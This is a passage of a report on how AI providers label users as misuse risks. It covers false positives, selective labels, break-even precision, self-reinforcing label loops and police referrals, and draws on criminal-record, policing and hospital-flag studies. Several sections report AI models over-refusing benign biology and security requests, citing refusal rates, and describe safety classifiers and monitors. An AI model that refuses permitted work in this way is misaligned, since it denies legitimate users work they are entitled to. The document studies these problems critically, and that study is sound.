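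The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often flagged a real problem with a payment but misidentified the cause. An AI provider could make a similar mistake about the hospital's tester, who really did write a phishing email.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some of the people the state accused lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some still fail credit checks. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused. Losing access to an AI model is usually much less serious than getting a $50,000 bill. The errors also had a different cause, since MiDAS applied a bad rule to a population in which real fraud was probably not especially rare. An AI provider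 could make the same mistake and have the base-rate problem as well.

### Why providers can't easily count their mistakes

Michigan could correct its findings because it could still ask employers for weekly wages. After an AI provider bans a user, it has no comparable record of what that user would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: a decision determines whether anyone ever observes the outcome needed to judge it. ("Label" here means a recorded outcome, such as "committed a crime", and not a risk label.)

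Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant, no one can see whether that person would have fled or committed another crime. Doctors face the same problem when they give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, which can distort estimates of an initial test's accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on this "verification bias" back to 1983.

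A court learns whether the defendants it released were arrested again, but an AI provider seldom learns what happened to a phishing email after its model wrote it. An account with no known misuse might therefore belong to a harmless user or to an attacker whom nobody has caught.

The next classifier can learn these errors. If the provider bans 100 security testers by mistake and records them as confirmed misusers, their conversations become examples of misuse in the training data. The next classifier then bans more testers, and fewer remain to provide examples of harmless security work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes may be wrong about people whom experts always screen out, because it has to extrapolate to them.

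Providers can learn about some of their errors. Successful appeals reveal a few, though only among users who appeal. A provider could also use disagreements between reviewers, as earlier work on selective labels did to test predictions. If a lenient reviewer restores accounts that a strict one would ban, the provider can see how those users behave afterward. Milder measures, such as making users wait for extra checks, also let the provider see later behavior, because those users can still use the model.

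*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which Anthropic uses to find weaknesses in its classifiers. The Clio system groups large numbers of conversations by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed, and the team compared each group's average score with how often the safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with many flags but low scores probably contained false positives.

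This method can show where a classifier goes wrong, but Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as the correct answers, so the comparison would not reveal a misconception about security testing that Claude and the classifiers shared. They do not give an overall false positive rate. They warn that if Anthropic used Clio's groups to ban accounts automatically, it might ban users who had broken no rules. For this reason, Anthropic did not act automatically on the groups alone, and authorized staff could read flagged conversations before deciding whether to act.

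### Which harmless users are most likely to get a label

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged some programming questions related to security or networking. They also flagged requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés contain personal details that a stalker might collect, and the combat statistics of characters in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. So the users at risk of being mislabeled include people whose work has nothing to do with computer security or biology.

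Security testers have a further disadvantage if the provider counts signs of misuse. Suppose a system looks for ten independent signs and labels anyone who shows at least five. If each sign has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary user's history, the system will wrongly label about 6 in 100,000 ordinary users. If each has a 20% chance of appearing in a tester's history, it will wrongly label about 3,300 in 100,000 testers. Testers are then about 500 times as likely to be wrongly labeled, even though each sign is only four times as common among them.

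Pollanen proves a general version of this result for people in heavily policed neighborhoods, who therefore accumulate more arrests and other records even if they are no more likely to commit a violent crime. In an illustration with partly correlated markers, precision is six times lower for the heavily policed group, though the illustration uses chosen numbers rather than data on real defendants. The general result should also apply to AI accounts wherever a provider adds up flags, but a system that also considered the context could do better.

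Two sources measure how often models refuse harmless biology requests, but neither reports how often a refusal led to a risk label. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign ones and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused essentially none, but it also refused none of the toxins, so its low error rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Refusal rates also vary widely between versions of OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's advanced biology test, GPT-5.4 Thinking refused about 30% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. That test did not include the monitors that can block an answer after the model writes it.

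Beyond these tests, the evidence is mostly complaints from users. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a virologist in Taiwan says they were blocked from getting an answer when they asked whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. The virologist could not apply for trusted access because their university had no institutional account. An immunology student in the United States reports being limited for half of their work. In another thread, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer reports getting a cyber abuse warning while doing what they considered ordinary software work.

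These accounts are plausible, and they fit what OpenAI says about friction. But people who have no trouble rarely post about it, and outsiders cannot check the conversations, so they cannot tell from the complaints how common errors are or whether any particular block was a mistake.

There is even less evidence about shared networks. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a user guesses that working through a remote desktop and several devices led to a suspension. No one appears to have published how often people lose access because of someone else in their organization.

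Speakers of less common languages might also be wrongly flagged more often, because a classifier has probably seen fewer examples of harmless conversation in those languages. This worry is reasonable but has not yet been measured. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio remained accurate at sorting conversations by topic in different languages, but that is a different task from deciding whether a conversation is dangerous, and they do not report false flags by language.

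### How accurate a label has to be

A label that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If one passenger in 100,000 carries a weapon, almost everyone who sets off an airport metal detector will be harmless, but few people would conclude that airports should stop checking them.

Let p be the precision of a label, B the harm that a measure prevents when applied to a misuser, and C the harm it does to a harmless user. The measure does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The break-even precision is therefore C / (B + C).

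The table applies this to the example with hypothetical costs. It counts only the effects a ban has beyond those of an extra check, because a provider that can choose the milder check should not credit the ban with preventing harm that the check would also have prevented.

| Measure | Harm prevented per misuser | Cost per harmless user | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check with a delay | $10,000 | $10 | 0.1% |
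| Ban on top of the extra check | $6,000 more | $4,000 more | 40% |

At a precision of 0.8%, the extra check is easily worthwhile, because it prevents $8 million of harm from the 800 misusers and costs the 100,000 harmless users $1 million. Banning all of these users would prevent another $4.8 million of harm but cost the harmless ones $400 million. If an independent second review raises precision to 42%, the benefits of a ban slightly exceed its costs. If the reviewer tends to repeat the classifier's mistakes and precision is only 11%, the costs again exceed the benefits.

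If extra checks slowed down every request for months, they might cost a harmless user $100 instead of $10. The break-even precision would then rise to about 1%, and a precision of 0.8% would no longer justify the checks. The test also considers only the total cost, so a measure could pass even if the same few thousand security testers and virologists bear most of it.

For serious penalties, some people would reject this kind of calculation and require an accusation to be at least more likely true than false. Pollanen uses that standard, a precision of 50%, as a benchmark for detaining defendants, but notes that US law has not settled what probability of future crime justifies detention. Even the 42% label would not support a ban by that standard.

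Providers could reply that some misuse is too destructive to wait for that much certainty. If each ban of a real misuser prevented an expected $1 million of additional harm, for example by slightly reducing the chance of an engineered pandemic, the break-even precision for a ban would fall to 0.4%. Providers would then be justified in banning people based on even the classifier's first labels, most of which are wrong. But the $1 million has to be harm that only a ban would prevent. If a provider could prevent most of it by withdrawing help with dangerous biology, it would have little reason to stop 100,000 harmless people from using the model for everything else.

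## How a risk label changes the way a person is treated later

Suppose two security testers ask an AI model the same question, and one of them still has a "higher risk" label from an earlier phishing drill. If the model refuses only that tester because of the label, the refusal is an example of secondary sanctioning, which is harsher treatment that results from having a label rather than from new conduct. If the provider instead became stricter because the tester had started asking for working malware, it would be responding to new conduct.

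Different treatment is sometimes reasonable. A nurse might ask a colleague to stand nearby while treating a patient who punched someone last month. This is justified because the patient's past makes violence more likely, and the precaution addresses that risk with little harm to him. Giving him fewer blood tests would be much harder to defend, since having hit someone doesn't make him less ill. The colleague's extra reports about him also wouldn't prove that he was getting worse, because nobody was standing nearby to report on the other patients.

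A risk label on an AI account can change how the account is treated. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse higher-risk accounts most of the dual-use security help that it typically gives to others. It is less clear whether the effects of such labels stay in proportion to the risk, and whether they create further evidence against the user. Studies of criminal records, police lists and hospital flags offer some evidence on both questions.

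### Employers who stopped at the criminal record

People with a label usually differ in other ways from people without one. Former prisoners have more trouble finding work, but they may also have more problems with drugs or alcohol, so the employment gap alone doesn't show that employers reject them for their records. Some researchers had concluded that prison itself reduced employment by 4% at most. Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, separated the effect of a record from these other differences by assigning the record at random.

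Pager sent two Black and two white male college students to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. They worked in same-race pairs, and both members of a pair applied to the same employer, a day apart, with equivalent schooling and work experience. In each pair, one student reported a felony conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute it, and 18 months in prison. The students swapped roles every week, so a difference in charm or appearance could not explain the results. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200.

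Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a criminal record and 17% of those with one. They called back 14% of Black applicants without a record, nearly three times the rate for those with one. The record seemed to do proportionally more damage to Black applicants, but that difference was not statistically significant in the full sample. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager et al., 2009) reports a later experiment in New York City that found a robust interaction between race and a prison record, meaning that the harm from the label depends partly on the applicant's race.

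Few of the Milwaukee employers looked into the record further. About 75% asked about convictions on their application forms, but only 27% said they would run a background check on all applicants, and only four of the 350 called a reference. One white tester spent nearly 45 minutes on an application to a trucking company, including a math test, and nobody raised concerns. Then a secretary took the form to the supervisor and came back to tell him the position was no longer open. Wisconsin law allowed employers to consider a crime only if it was closely related to the job, so the effect might be larger in states without such a law.

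The experiment shows that the label alone halved a qualified white applicant's chance of a callback. It covers only the first stage of hiring, in one city, for one kind of crime, and it doesn't show that employers were wrong to expect more problems from former prisoners on average. A few employers seemed to prefer former prisoners, and one owner said people just out of prison tended to work harder.

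A mistaken label may harm a person even after someone corrects it. Pager describes a 1962 experiment in which Schwartz and Skolnick sent employers four versions of an application for an unskilled hotel job. One applicant had been convicted of assault, one had been tried and acquitted, one had been acquitted and had a letter from the judge confirming it, and one had no record. Employers were less likely to consider any of the first three than the applicant with no record.

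Like these employers, an AI provider loses little by turning away one suspicious person, so it has little reason to investigate. It has much better evidence, because it can read months of conversations, while the employers had only a form. But a label on an AI account can affect every later request, whereas an employer's rejection is a single decision and the applicant can apply elsewhere.

### More scrutiny and more arrests

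Police may keep paying attention to someone after an arrest, so the first arrest can lead to others. The later arrests could mean that the person is committing more crimes, or that the police are catching more of the crimes the person was already committing. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using arrest records alone, so they need a measure of behavior that doesn't come from the police.

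Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, combined official arrest records with a long-running study of young people in Chicago. Of 1,249 youths, 58 were first arrested during the study period. The team matched 43 of these to 126 youths who had not been arrested but had similar families, friends and neighborhoods. A first arrest increased both later offending and later arrests, but the effect on arrests was substantially larger and mostly independent of the effect on offending. Liberman and colleagues called the effect on arrests secondary sanctioning. The effect on offending is called secondary deviance and would call for a different remedy.

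The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 43 arrested youths. *Under the Radar or Under Arrest* (Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, 2019) is a larger study that followed 532 boys in California after their first arrest, along with 99 who admitted to similar behavior but had no arrests. The table shows how many had a new arrest by an interview six months later, excluding probation violations.

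| How the justice system handled the first arrest | Boys with complete records | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 99 | 0% |
| Minor sanction, then dismissal | 106 | 14% |
| Diversion from court, with supervision | 162 | 19% |
| Court-ordered probation | 171 | 28% |
| Formal finding by a juvenile court | 88 | 23% |

The most informative group is the boys with the mildest outcome, who might have had to write a letter of apology or pay a small sum to the victim. Afterward, they reported committing fewer offenses than before, while the boys without an arrest reported about as many. Yet police later arrested 14% of the first group and none of the second. A difference remained after adjusting for the offenses the boys reported at the second interview.

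The label probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Beardslee and colleagues recruited the comparison group through friends' nominations and flyers, and chose boys whom the police had never caught. Some of these boys may have been unusually good at avoiding the police, or may have lived where officers rarely patrolled. Either would also have reduced their arrests over the next six months, whether or not the label affected the other boys.

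The study also shows how a label can create new ways to get into trouble. Among boys with a juvenile court finding, about 14% faced a formal accusation of violating probation, compared with fewer than 1% of those diverted from court. Probation can include a curfew or a ban on meeting certain people, so a boy can violate it by doing something that is legal for his friends. A stricter refusal boundary could have a similar effect on an AI account. The system might answer a question about testing a login page for most users but refuse it for a labeled user, adding another refusal to that user's record.

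In March 2013, Chicago's police department put 426 people on its Strategic Subjects List before any new crime. An algorithm estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, based on arrests alongside people who were later killed. The department sent the names to commanders in 22 districts with little guidance about what to do with them. Most of the commanders told their officers to contact the people on the list.

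*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, listed people were 39% more likely to have a recorded interaction with the police, though officers ordered to contact them may also have recorded those interactions more diligently. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, and were an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

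That last result is based on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group, so a few cases could change it considerably. The additional police contact did not explain it. The police told the researchers it happened because, after a shooting, they used the list of likely victims to look for possible suspects.

Some of the nine may have been guilty, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the list may have helped the police identify real shooters. Being on the list may also have led people to commit more shootings. The team found little sign of this but could not rule it out, because the records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. The police replied that the system's predictions had since improved, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. Better predictions would put more of the right people on the list but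 wouldn't determine how officers used it.

Investigators at an AI company looking for the source of a phishing campaign might begin with the accounts that already have a risk label, because those are the easiest to find. They would then discover more evidence in labeled accounts than in unlabeled ones, even if both groups contained the same amount.

### Hospital flags and the care patients receive

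Hospitals flag patients who have threatened or attacked staff, so that the next nurse or doctor can take precautions. About three-quarters of emergency nurses have been physically assaulted during their careers, according to *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023). Like an AI provider that labels a user as a risk, a hospital that flags a patient also has to keep serving that person.

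Agarwal and colleagues examined almost 427,000 visits to three emergency departments in Philadelphia from 2017 to 2019. Only 683 patients, or 3.5 in every 1,000, had a flag. On visits when a flag was in place, patients had fewer laboratory tests, scans and medications, and they were more likely to leave against medical advice or before seeing a clinician.

If the flags led to fewer tests, patients were losing care that had little to do with staff safety. But flagged visits differed in other ways. Staff put 9.8% of them in the least urgent category, compared with 3.0% of other visits, and people with minor complaints usually need fewer tests. Patients who walk out also miss tests. The comparison of tests does not appear to adjust for either difference. The evidence on length of stay is unclear too, since the paper describes flagged visits as shorter but gives them a longer median stay, 292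 minutes compared with 284.

The evidence of unequal flagging is clearer. Staff had flagged 4.0 of every 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 of every 1,000 White patients, and the gap remained after adjustment for age, sex, urgency and other factors. Among flagged patients, the differences between the groups were smaller. Black patients had no scans on 62.7% of flagged visits, compared with 56.2% for White patients. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend first reducing bias in who gets a flag. Their records don't show why staff placed each flag, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gap came from differences in patients' behavior.

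*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* comes closer to comparing similar conduct. Staff in a pediatric emergency department labeled Black youths as a high aggression risk more often than White youths, even when the screening tool recorded similar answers. Staff may have known things the tool did not record. But if two children behave the same way and only one is flagged, the flag's later effects add to that first difference in treatment.

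Flagging patients can identify those more likely to be violent without producing a lasting drop in violence. *Evaluation of a violence risk assessment system (the Alert System)* (Kling, Yassi and colleagues, 2011) studied a hospital in British Columbia that flagged patients at risk of violence and trained its staff to prevent it. The odds of a violent incident were 7.74 times as high for flagged patients as for others. The rate of violent incidents fell while the hospital was introducing the system, then returned to its earlier level.

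Kling and colleagues take the high odds as a sign that the flags identified the right patients. That is probably true to a large extent, but staff who expect trouble might also report shouting that they would ignore from someone else, or call security early and provoke a struggle. Either would raise the odds ratio, so the ratio alone can't show how much of the violence the flags predicted, how much they caused, and how much was recorded only because the patient was flagged.

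### Labels that led to better treatment

The best-known success of a risk label comes from the veterans' hospital in Portland, Oregon. *Managing Violent Patient Incidents* (Sparr, Drummond and Hamilton, 1988) describes how a committee there began tracking disruptive incidents, then introduced an electronic flag to alert clinical and security staff to violence-prone patients. Violent incidents among the flagged patients fell by more than 90%, according to *Hospital Violence Reduction Among High-Risk Patients* (Drummond, Sparr and Gordon, 1989).

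Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. A hospital tends to flag patients after an unusually bad period, and many people behave better afterward whether or not anyone intervenes. The study compared patients with their own past and had no control group, so it can't separate this improvement from the effect of the flag. Still, a fall of more than 90% is large, and if flags mainly made staff report more, there would have been a rise instead.

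The Portland staff also seem to have used the flag to plan a patient's care. In Relias Media's *‘Flagging’ disruptive patients reduces violence*, Drummond recalls a patient who kept calling and was getting more and more upset. The staff agreed with him that he could call on Sundays and Thursdays, so his calls were restricted but he knew exactly when he could make them. He called less often, but according to Drummond he "still felt connected".

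Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards*, in which staff on some wards carried out a standard risk assessment after each patient was admitted and had to consider preventive measures for anyone at high risk. Severe aggressive incidents fell by an estimated 41% and the use of coercive measures by 27%, while little changed on the control wards. The incidents that still occurred were no less severe. Staff used less coercion overall when they identified dangerous patients this way, which suggests that risk labels don't always lead to harsher treatment.

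Staff on the wards and at the Portland hospital worked out what would help a particular high-risk person, either because they had to or because they did so in practice. Chicago's police and the hospital in British Columbia lacked this step. Chicago's commanders got little more than names, and Kling and colleagues concluded that the British Columbia hospital's Alert System did not give staff the resources or procedures to prevent violence once they had flagged someone. In *Rehabilitation professionals’ perspectives and experiences with the use of technologies*, staff at a Canadian institution likewise regarded electronic safety alerts as ineffective at preventing violence. These places differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

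For an AI account, the closest thing to such a plan is OpenAI's prompt to apply for trusted access. A provider could go further and ask the hospital's tester which systems the contract covers, then allow work on those systems but stay strict about everything else. This would be harder than agreeing on two days for phone calls, because an intruder could forge a contract.

People who see a risk label can also soften its effects by disagreeing with it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing some offenders. The judges responded to the scores but often departed from what the scores implied. They were particularly lenient with young defendants, even though youth raises the score. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending.

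Whether judges were right to override the risk scores depends on the purpose of sentencing. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may accept a higher risk of another crime. Either way, the score did not determine the sentence. A human reviewer at an AI company could use similar discretion over an account, but a model with a stricter boundary has much less. It will refuse the tester's request unless its training or the conversation gives it a reason not to.

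### How the tester's label could confirm itself

Suppose the phishing drill produces 15 flags in a month and the provider labels the tester's account "higher risk". The provider keeps the label on any account that gets at least 12 flags the following month. After the drill, the tester returns to routine work, which involves 100 dual-use requests a month. At the rate for ordinary accounts, the monitors would flag five of these, and the provider would remove the label.

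But the account is now monitored more widely than an ordinary one. If this monitoring, which now covers the phishing email, doubles the share of requests flagged from 5% to 10%, the tester gets ten flags instead of five without having done anything differently.

The model also applies the stricter boundary and refuses 60 of the 100 requests. The tester still has to finish the job, so they reword each of the 60, roughly as OpenAI advises, and resend it. The monitors now check 160 dual-use requests and flag 16 of them.

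| Situation | Dual-use requests | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Label, with wider monitoring only | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Label, with wider monitoring and reworded requests | 160 | 10% | 16 |

The provider therefore keeps the label. A reviewer might even see the history as escalation, because a phishing email was followed by a month of repeated attempts to get around refusals. The attempts are new behavior, but the refusals caused them, and the tester's purpose hasn't changed.

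These numbers are all hypothetical, but they show why a reviewer needs to know how many flags to expect from a harmless account *with the label*. If flags occurred independently, an account that averaged five a month would get 16 or more in fewer than one month in 10,000, so 16 would look like strong evidence that something was wrong. But 16 would be ordinary for an account that averaged 16 a month, since it would get at least that many in more than half of all months.

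The loop doesn't have to continue. With a threshold of 20 flags, the tester would lose the label after a month. A reviewer who read the conversations might find the contract and see that the work was authorized. A real intruder who went through the same steps would also produce more flags, so a provider has good reason to watch labeled accounts more closely. But it would be wrong to count those flags as if it had been watching everyone equally closely.

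A mistaken label can also appear to work. If the tester gets tired of the refusals and takes all security work to another company's model, the flags will drop to zero. The provider might conclude that the stricter treatment had deterred a dangerous user, even though the tester was harmless.

### What data would reveal the loop

AI providers could investigate how a risk label affects later treatment more easily than the police can. Liberman and colleagues needed a separate source of information about offending because the police don't see most of what unarrested people do. A provider receives requests from both labeled and unlabeled users, and can apply the same monitor to all of them.

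The simplest test is to rerun requests from labeled accounts through the standard monitors, without the label or the extra history. In the example, the tester's 160 requests would produce eight flags instead of 16, too few to keep the label. If many accounts kept their labels only because of flags that the standard monitors would not have raised, the provider would know that the labels were partly sustaining themselves. Some of those additional flags might be correct, so reviewers would have to read a sample of the conversations.

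Rescoring would not remove the effect of the reworded requests, since the tester would not have sent them without the refusals. To account for that effect, a provider could compare accounts just above the threshold for a label with accounts just below it. The two groups should be almost equally risky at first, so a sudden difference in later flags at the threshold would probably come from the label. Saunders and colleagues note that Chicago's original plan for its list would have suited this comparison. But the police then used their own judgment about whom to include, which made the cutoff less clear.

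A provider could also copy Pager's method and assign the label at random among borderline accounts, leaving half of them under standard treatment for a month. This would be reckless with someone who seemed to be building a biological weapon, but much easier to defend for accounts the provider was unsure about anyway. If labeled users had more flags from the wider monitoring but no more than the others from the standard monitors, the extra flags would reflect closer scrutiny, not worse behavior.

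These tests would not show whether reviewers judge a request more harshly because they know about the label. A provider could test this by giving reviewers, either people or language models, identical conversations and adding a note to a random half saying that the user had been flagged before. Some conversations should come from security testers whose contracts the provider has checked, because if the note led reviewers to label more of these as misuse, they would be wrong. Others should contain known attacks, since the note might help reviewers catch more of them.

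Studies could compare the effects of different kinds of information about a user. Brown and colleagues found that a user's earlier prompts can help a language model detect misuse, but a note that reads only "higher risk" contains much less information. Without the earlier conversations, a reviewer can't check the first judgment and has to either trust the note or ignore it.

A note on a user's account could say that a reviewer had examined an earlier flag and cleared the user. Schwartz and Skolnick found that employers held a trial against job applicants even when a letter from a judge confirmed the acquittal. If reviewers at an AI company reacted the same way, hiding cleared flags from them would protect the user better than adding an explanation.

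## When a label reaches the police, employers or other companies

If OpenAI mistakenly labels the hospital's security tester a misuse risk, it can remove the label and treat the account normally again. The mistake is harder to undo once OpenAI has told the police or an employer, because they make their own decisions about the tester and may never hear that OpenAI has changed its mind.

| Recipient | What the recipient learns | What triggers it | Does the user find out? |
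|---|---|---|---|
| Police | In known cases, the user's identity and messages | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | OpenAI makes no public promise to tell them |
| The business whose product the person uses | That a particular safety identifier has received a warning or block | For a block, a violation identified with high confidence | The business decides what to tell them |
| Other AI companies | Mainly methods of attack, as far as is publicly known | No published standard for individual users | No known rule requires it |

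OpenAI may also alert parents whose account is linked to their teenager's if human reviewers see possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress, but it doesn't show them the conversation.

### Alerts to the business that runs the account

Businesses that use OpenAI's API can route OpenAI's warning and deactivation notices about a safety identifier straight to the staff who investigate abuse or answer support questions. OpenAI may not know whose identifier it is, but the business can look that up.

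Suppose the tester gets hospital work through a security firm, which also supplies the AI tool. The firm gets a notice that OpenAI has blocked the tester's identifier, while the tester may see only that the tool has stopped working. The firm is better placed than OpenAI to resolve this, because it has the contract and could confirm in minutes that the phishing email was part of the job. It could also decide the tester is too much trouble and hire someone else. The employers in Pager's Milwaukee study rarely looked beyond the criminal record, and a firm that risks losing its own access to OpenAI's models has an extra reason to be cautious. Nobody seems to have studied what businesses do with these notices.

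### What OpenAI requires before it calls the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a violent conversation can lead to a police referral. Automated systems first flag the account or conversation. Trained staff then read it in context, including any pattern over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and may consult mental health and behavioral experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

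This process is much more careful than an automated block. OpenAI reviews users' appeals against bans, but it doesn't say whether someone it has reported can contest the report, or whether it tells the police when a related appeal succeeds.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police after a user in Canada, whom it had banned but not reported, killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

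In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. The Standard, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to act and some thought the danger was real. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so and banned the account instead.

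The teenager then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing returning banned users did not catch. On February 10, 2026, the teenager, by then 18, shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The shooter also died. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. It discovered the second account only once the shooter's name was public.

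Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting. Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the country's AI minister to explain why the company had not reported the account. In June 2025, OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold required. Under the new criteria, a user can pose an imminent risk even without discussing the target, means or timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

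Some of these changes seem to have come before the shooting, since O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by February, it apparently did not apply the looser criteria to accounts it had banned earlier. A provider that lowers its threshold could review its old bans, and the serious ones should be few enough for people to read.

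This is the strongest case for acting on a risk label. The automated flag was correct, human reviewers took it seriously, and a report to the police would have left them eight months to act. The ban may even have made the danger harder to see, because the user learned that OpenAI had noticed, and the company could no longer watch the account, where any planning might have become more specific. The ban also didn't alert anyone who could visit the house.

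It is less clear that a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has not released the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how much evidence the police would have had. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the account is an important concession, but the company made it knowing what the user went on to do. A fair test of the new criteria would apply them to every account that OpenAI reviewed for violence in June 2025 and count how many of the accounts that met them belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

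### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Victims and their families sued the company in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the government of British Columbia filed its own suit there in September. In its filing, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a report to the RCMP, that the company's leaders refused, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

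No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the families' claims to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also says the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand over the chat history.

On June 10, 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and AI chatbots. Chatbot companies would need protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill would not require companies to report dangerous users. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that they would instead have to publish their policies and internal statistics.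 A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and fines could reach C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The bill had not become law by October, when the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) set out its possible effects on constitutional rights.

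*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by the Canadian civil liberties group JCCF, argues that unclear duties and large penalties would give companies a strong incentive to err on the side of caution. Lawsuits add to the pressure to report. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over a report it didn't make, while a person it reported by mistake might never learn where the police got their information. Published statistics could correct some of this imbalance, but only if they include the number of reports that proved unfounded.

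### What is known about the people AI companies have reported

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not said which countries they went to or how many led to an arrest. It also has not said how many it made in earlier quarters, so the effect of the looser criteria on the total is unknown. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027 and another every six months, but has not committed to including error rates for referrals.

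Reports about child abuse are far more common than referrals for violence. OpenAI sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse that forwards them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of the referrals for violence, though the number of people reported is smaller because OpenAI may file several reports about one user.

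Police also request data from OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for account content, which typically require a search warrant, and disclosed data in response to 62. It received 146 such requests in the following six months. These requests are separate from OpenAI's own referrals, but a referral could lead to one.

In one Florida case, a referral worked much as OpenAI intends. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The local police then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threats and harassment (凤凰网, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation. He also lost his job at an investment bank (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). The police had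 strong evidence from outside ChatGPT, and the woman may well have been in danger.

In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer on June 19 after he spent almost two months sending ChatGPT messages about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and dying himself. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), which carries the BBC's account, reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the cybercrime unit said the search corroborated everything OpenAI had provided.

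According to his lawyer, the farmer was talking nonsense to a chatbot and never took a step toward a crime. Under Brazilian law, an offense normally begins only when a person starts to carry it out. The farmer was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation was taking too long. As of mid-September, prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son.

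Most people would want the police to hear about those messages, and the investigation was still open, so it would be unfair to call the referral a mistake. But 54 days in jail without a charge is a severe result for a case that began with a company's risk assessment.

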